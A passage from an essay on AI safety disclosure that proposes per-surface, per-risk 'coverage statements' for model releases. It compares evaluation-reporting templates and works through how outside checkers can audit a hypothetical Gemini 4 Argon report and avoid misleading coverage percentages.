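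The objection is stronger for biological weapons, where probing is slow and may get an account closed, so learning which surface is weakest could save an attacker real effort. The developer could write "withheld" for that risk on every surface, so that the missing entries don't single one out, and show the full table to outside auditors. The public would then have to trust auditors it can't check. Brundage and colleagues similarly suggest publishing a redacted version of audit reports and giving the full text to boards, executives and in some cases regulators.

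Product plans are easier to protect, because the published table needs to list only surfaces that are already open. Trials with a partner are harder, because a company might not want competitors to know about a trial that can reach thousands of people, as the one with Be My Eyes did. A reasonable compromise would be to give participants the relevant lines of the table and publish those lines when the trial ends or passes a set number of users.

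### A vague sentence and a precise one

Suppose Larch's developer had replaced the table with "Larch underwent extensive safety testing across modalities before release." That sentence would be true if the team had tried 20 spoken prompts on an early version in January. It would also leave readers unsure whether the testing covered browser control, which isn't a modality and opened a week after the release.

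A precise version would read, "Before the March 3 launch, we tested larch-0224 for self-harm in typed chat and voice, with production safeguards on. We tested browser control for prompt injection only after it launched, and we have not tested copies on outside hosts." This takes 39 words instead of 9, but an auditor can check almost every phrase.

A company can provide much of a coverage statement in two sentences. xAI's *Grok 4.20 model card* (2026) explains that the model can run in single-agent or multi-agent mode, and that xAI ran its evaluations in single-agent mode unless otherwise stated. Readers can therefore tell which mode each result in the card comes from. These two sentences don't give a reason to expect the same results in multi-agent mode. If the rest of the card doesn't either, a checker should record that it states no basis for extending the single-agent results to that mode.

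Vague answers should get no credit. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), which scores companies on transparency, asked what methods Google used to acquire its training data. According to CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, Google answered that it used "most of these industry methods" and then described the kinds of data it had. The scorers gave this 0 and marked it "Not disclosed". This is strict, but readers can't tell from "most" which methods Google left out, and "most modalities" in a safety report would have the same problem.

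A test's name can also leave out which modalities the test covered. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, compared the dangerous-capability tests that eight of them had described. It lists a virology test with pictures for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, and the same test marked "text-only" for Grok 4. Anyone comparing the scores by test name alone would be comparing questions that need a picture with questions that don't.

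### What three reporting templates leave out

Researchers have proposed several templates for reporting evaluations. *Audit Cards* (2025) has six headings: who the evaluators were, the scope, the method, what the evaluators could access, how they protected the integrity of the process, and how others reviewed the work. *STREAM* (2025) is a standard for model reports that initially covers chemical and biological tests. Developers who follow it explain what each test measures, how they ran it, and how the result affected their decisions.

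*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) combines a template with a working website. It is a separate project from *EvalCards*, which the first section mentioned. The team reviewed 52 papers on evaluation practice and interviewed people who run or use evaluations. Their site automatically collects published scores, and covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results. It traces each score through up to five levels, from a family of tests down to the exact scoring rule. It also shows who reported the score and flags missing settings, gaps in documentation, and differences that make two scores hard to compare.

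| Template | What it is good for | What a coverage statement adds |
|---|---|---|
| Audit Cards | Judging who did the testing and how freely they could work | A line per surface, dates against launch, and a reason for each carried-over result |
| STREAM | Judging one chemical or biological test in depth | Other risks, and the surfaces to which the result applies |
| Evaluation Cards | Comparing scores from many sources | The surface, the basis for applying a score to it, and the launch date |

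A careful author could fit some of the missing items into Audit Cards under "scope", but it has no heading specifically for surfaces. All three templates also start from a test that someone ran. A voice mode that nobody tested has no score or evaluation report, so it wouldn't appear in any of them. The safety card for open-weight models described in the section on fine-tuning handles this better because it has boxes for what the developer did not evaluate.

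Still, a company should use these templates as well as a coverage statement. The statement shows, for example, that the company tested voice, and a template like STREAM helps readers judge how good the test was. Even ordinary benchmark results often lack that kind of detail. Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5% of the results in their collection lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. When a developer and an outsider both reported the same result, developers supplied these settings 0.0% of the time and outsiders 16.6%. When several organisations reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases.

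The extra work is a fair objection to adding another document. Reuel and colleagues argue that filling in new forms by hand duplicates work, and that companies have not widely adopted this kind of documentation. They therefore extract information automatically and accept partly completed cards.

A company could generate most entries in a coverage statement from its test logs. A statement covering ten surfaces and six risks would have 60 lines. At five minutes a line, it would take five hours to complete, far less than running the tests. Poor logs are the bigger problem. Two teams may find that they tested different snapshots, or nobody may remember whether the filters were on. A small developer might then have to repeat a test or write "unknown". Both are unwelcome just before a launch, but otherwise the company would be publishing a score without knowing what it applied to.

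### How to check a published report

Until companies publish coverage statements, outsiders have to reconstruct them. Two people can do this with public documents:

1. List the surfaces from launch posts, model lists, developer guides and release notes. Do this before opening the safety report, or its headings will shape the list.
2. Save dated copies of every document, since companies edit them.
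3. For each surface and risk, look for evidence and copy the exact sentence with its page number.
4. Classify the evidence.
5. Note when the test finished, when the surface opened and when the company published the result.
6. Have the second person repeat steps 3 to 5 from the same saved copies, without seeing the first person's answers.

The classes in step 4 are mainly the three kinds of basis in the coverage statement. A checker also needs classes for surfaces the company says it didn't test, surfaces whose results it withholds, and surfaces it doesn't offer. If none of these classes applies, the entry should be "not stated", followed by the names and dates of the documents searched.

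"Not stated" is different from "untested". The Future of Life Institute writes "Not Mentioned" where it found no cybersecurity tests for the models from DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba, which is right because any of the three may have run tests privately. Some disclosures are partial. The institute records that Meta mentioned expert-designed tests of whether Llama 4 helps with chemical and biological weapons, but did not disclose their scope or method. In an entry on Google, the AI Agent Index similarly notes that the company mentioned outside testers without naming them. A checker should keep that wording instead of changing it to "yes" or "no".

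The second person matters because classification involves judgement. One careful reader might classify GPT-Live-1's scores on users' recordings as surface-specific test results, while another might suspect that the model was tested on transcripts and classify them as text results carried over to voice.

Suppose two checkers each classify 40 lines, with these totals:

| Class | First checker | Second checker |
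|---|---|---|
| Surface-specific test | 20 | 18 |
| Carried-over result | 8 | 10 |
| Not stated | 12 | 12 |

They agree on 34 lines, or 85%. But they would sometimes agree by luck, even if each had assigned these labels at random. The expected rate of lucky agreement is

(20 × 18 + 8 × 10 + 12 × 12) / 40² = 0.365.

Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, is the checkers' agreement beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, which here is (0.85 − 0.365) / (1 − 0.365) ≈ 0.76. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For comparison, two of the reviewers for *Evaluation Cards* sorted 730 recommendations from the literature and reached kappas between 0.865 and 0.895 on questions with a single answer.

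The checkers should then discuss the six lines they disagree on, and publish both the settled answers and the original kappa. If most disagreements are between "surface-specific" and "carried over", the company's wording is probably the cause, and the checkers can ask it to clarify. Having a second person check the first one's answers, as in the Silent Updates Scorecard, is quicker, but people tend to accept an answer they have already seen.

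### Gemini 4 Argon

Google's release of Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026 is a good practice case because finding out what Google released takes nearly as much work as reading the safety report. Kavukcuoglu announced the model for coding, office work and cyber defence on September 30 in *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). In a second post, on October 13, Kavukcuoglu opened it to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers. Google published its safety post, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), the same day. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (Google, 2026) has only a month on its cover, so a checker needs another source for the exact date.

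Many of the surfaces that people associate with Gemini run on models other than gemini-4-argon. Google's model list has separate entries for live conversation, speech generation, image generation and ready-made agents. At least for the API, live voice results therefore belong in a different document, and it would be a mistake to criticize the Argon report for omitting them. The Gemini app needs its own check because an app can use several models in one interface.

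The working sheet below shows what a checker would know after reading the launch posts, Google's documentation and the safety report's headings, but before reading the report's chapters in full.

| Surface | What Google's documents establish | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Typed requests | Argon opened on October 13 | Find the tools, settings and safeguards for each test |
| Live voice | Gemini 3.8 Live, a separate model, opened on September 15 | Enter "separate model" for the API, and use the Gemini 3.8 Audio card |
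| Image input | Google's model pages list inputs and outputs | If Argon accepts images, look for tests that used them |
| Image output | Nano Banana 2.1, a separate model, opened on October 6 | Use that model's card, which has the same date |
| Computer use | The tool left preview on October 30 | Confirm that it supports Argon, then look for test dates |
| Ready-made agents | Google released a new version of its Antigravity agent on September 17 | Find out which model it runs on and where its results are |
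| Fine-tuning | Google opened it fully for Gemini 3.8 Flash on November 20 | Add a line for Argon only if Google offers tuning for Argon |
| Long context | Google's cards give the maximum length | Compare that length with the longest test prompt |
| Trusted access | The report has a section on the Fairwind Program | Find out whether participants get different safeguards |

Google's page for an older model, *Gemini 3.6 Flash*, lists text, images, video, audio and PDFs as inputs, but only text as output. A coverage statement for a model like that needs a line for audio recordings that users upload, even though the model can't speak. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) gives a context window of up to a million tokens, and a figure like that belongs beside the length of the test prompts.

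Google DeepMind's *Model cards* index has separate cards for audio and image models but none under the Antigravity name. The results could be in the card for whichever model the agent uses, so the lack of an Antigravity card isn't evidence of missing tests. The index also gives only the latest date for each card. For instance, the Gemini 3.8 Audio entry is dated September 24, nine days after Gemini 3.8 Live opened, and a checker can't tell from the index whether Google had published an earlier version on the day Live opened.

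Computer use is the hardest line to assign a date to. October 30 was 17 days after Argon's release, but developers had been able to use the tool in preview with Gemini 3.5 Flash since June 24, and Google allows customers to use preview models in production. A test finished in September would be pre-launch by the October date but post-launch by the June one. The relevant date is June 24 for people using Gemini 3.5 Flash and, for Argon, the day its customers first had access to the tool.

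According to Google's developer guide *Computer Use*, which covers agents that control browsers, phones and desktop computers, the scanner that looks for hidden instructions in screenshots is off unless the developer turns it on. A prompt injection score with the scanner on would therefore describe a safer product than the default one. The Next Web's *Gemini 3.5 Flash can now see and control your screen* reported that Google said it had specially trained the model against prompt injection but had not supported the claim with published research or red-team results. A checker should look for such results in later cards, but should not assume that they would apply to Argon.

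The fine-tuning entry comes from Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*, which name Gemini 3.8 Flash. The same notes mention Gemini 4 Neon and a cybersecurity version of it, so a checker should also confirm that any claim about "Gemini 4" is about Argon.

Most of the headings in the Argon report name risks, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The section headed "Coverage Evaluations" seems to be about which kinds of misuse the safeguards catch, not which modalities, tools and deployment surfaces the testing covered, because it comes under misuse safeguards and is divided into cybersecurity and weapons.

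A report organised by risk can contain all the facts about surfaces without having a heading for them. The sections on elicitation (how testers tried to bring out the model's full abilities) are a sensible place to look for tools and settings. In the 11-page main assessment of manipulation, the checker should find out whether people read the model's words or heard them, because the GPT-4o studies measured the two differently. The section on cheating and overreach may show what the model could do in its agent tests.

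If the chapters also contain nothing about a surface, the entry should read "not stated in the October 2026 report or the October 13 model card". If image input had this entry, a hospital that wanted to use Argon on scans would know that it had to ask Google or run its own tests. A checker who wrote "untested" would be claiming more than the documents support, because Google may have tested image input without reporting it.

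### Why the share of surfaces tested can mislead

After a check like this, it is tempting to publish a single figure. Suppose Larch has ten surfaces and the developer has tested eight of them. The other two are voice, with 35% of all sessions, and a browser agent, with 5%. The coverage then depends on what the checker counts:

| What the checker counts | Total | On tested surfaces | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
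| Surfaces | 10 | 8 | 80% |
| Sessions per week | 100 million | 60 million | 60% |
| Payments and messages sent per week | 2 million | 100,000 | 5% |

All three percentages come from the same formula, Σwᵢtᵢ / Σwᵢ, where tᵢ is 1 if the developer tested surface i and 0 if not, and wᵢ is its weight. Counting surfaces gives each the same weight, so a settings page that hardly anyone opens counts as much as an agent that can empty a bank account.

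The first figure is also easy to manipulate. If the developer lists typed chat separately for the web, iPhone and Android, it has tested 10 of 12 surfaces, or 83%, without running another test. If it instead groups the untested voice and browser agent surfaces as "new features", it has tested 8 of 9, or 89%. But if it tested each of the original eight surfaces for only two of six risks, it has covered 16 of 60 combinations of surface and risk, or 27%.

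Weighting by use is better for common harms, such as poor answers to people in distress, but it can hide a rare, severe one. A cybersecurity version open to 200 vetted firms might account for 0.01% of sessions but most of the potential for damage. No single set of weights works for every risk, so the full table is more useful than any percentage. A one-sentence summary should name two untested surfaces: the most heavily used one and the one with the greatest power to act. Companies that consider exact usage figures confidential could publish bands, such as under 1%, 1% to 10% and over 10%.

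Any published table will also tempt companies to fill it in with little testing. Larch's developer could send 20 prompts through voice, see no failures and change the entry from "none" to "surface-specific test". The number of prompts therefore belongs in the "basis" column, so that readers can work out that the true failure rate could still be about 14%.

The number doesn't show whether the prompts were too easy, though. Brundage and colleagues worry that audits could turn into a "checkbox exercise", and they want auditors to choose their own measures instead of confirming the company's. Someone with access to the prompts could spot a weak test that looks adequate in the table. Without such a person, readers can learn from a coverage statement which surfaces have no test, but not whether the tests were any good.

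Outside scorecards could make companies less willing to disclose gaps in their testing. If a scorecard gives no credit for either "we did not test voice" or silence about voice, a company gains nothing by admitting the gap and may get bad press. Graders should score the admission higher than silence, because customers who read it know to test voice before relying on it.
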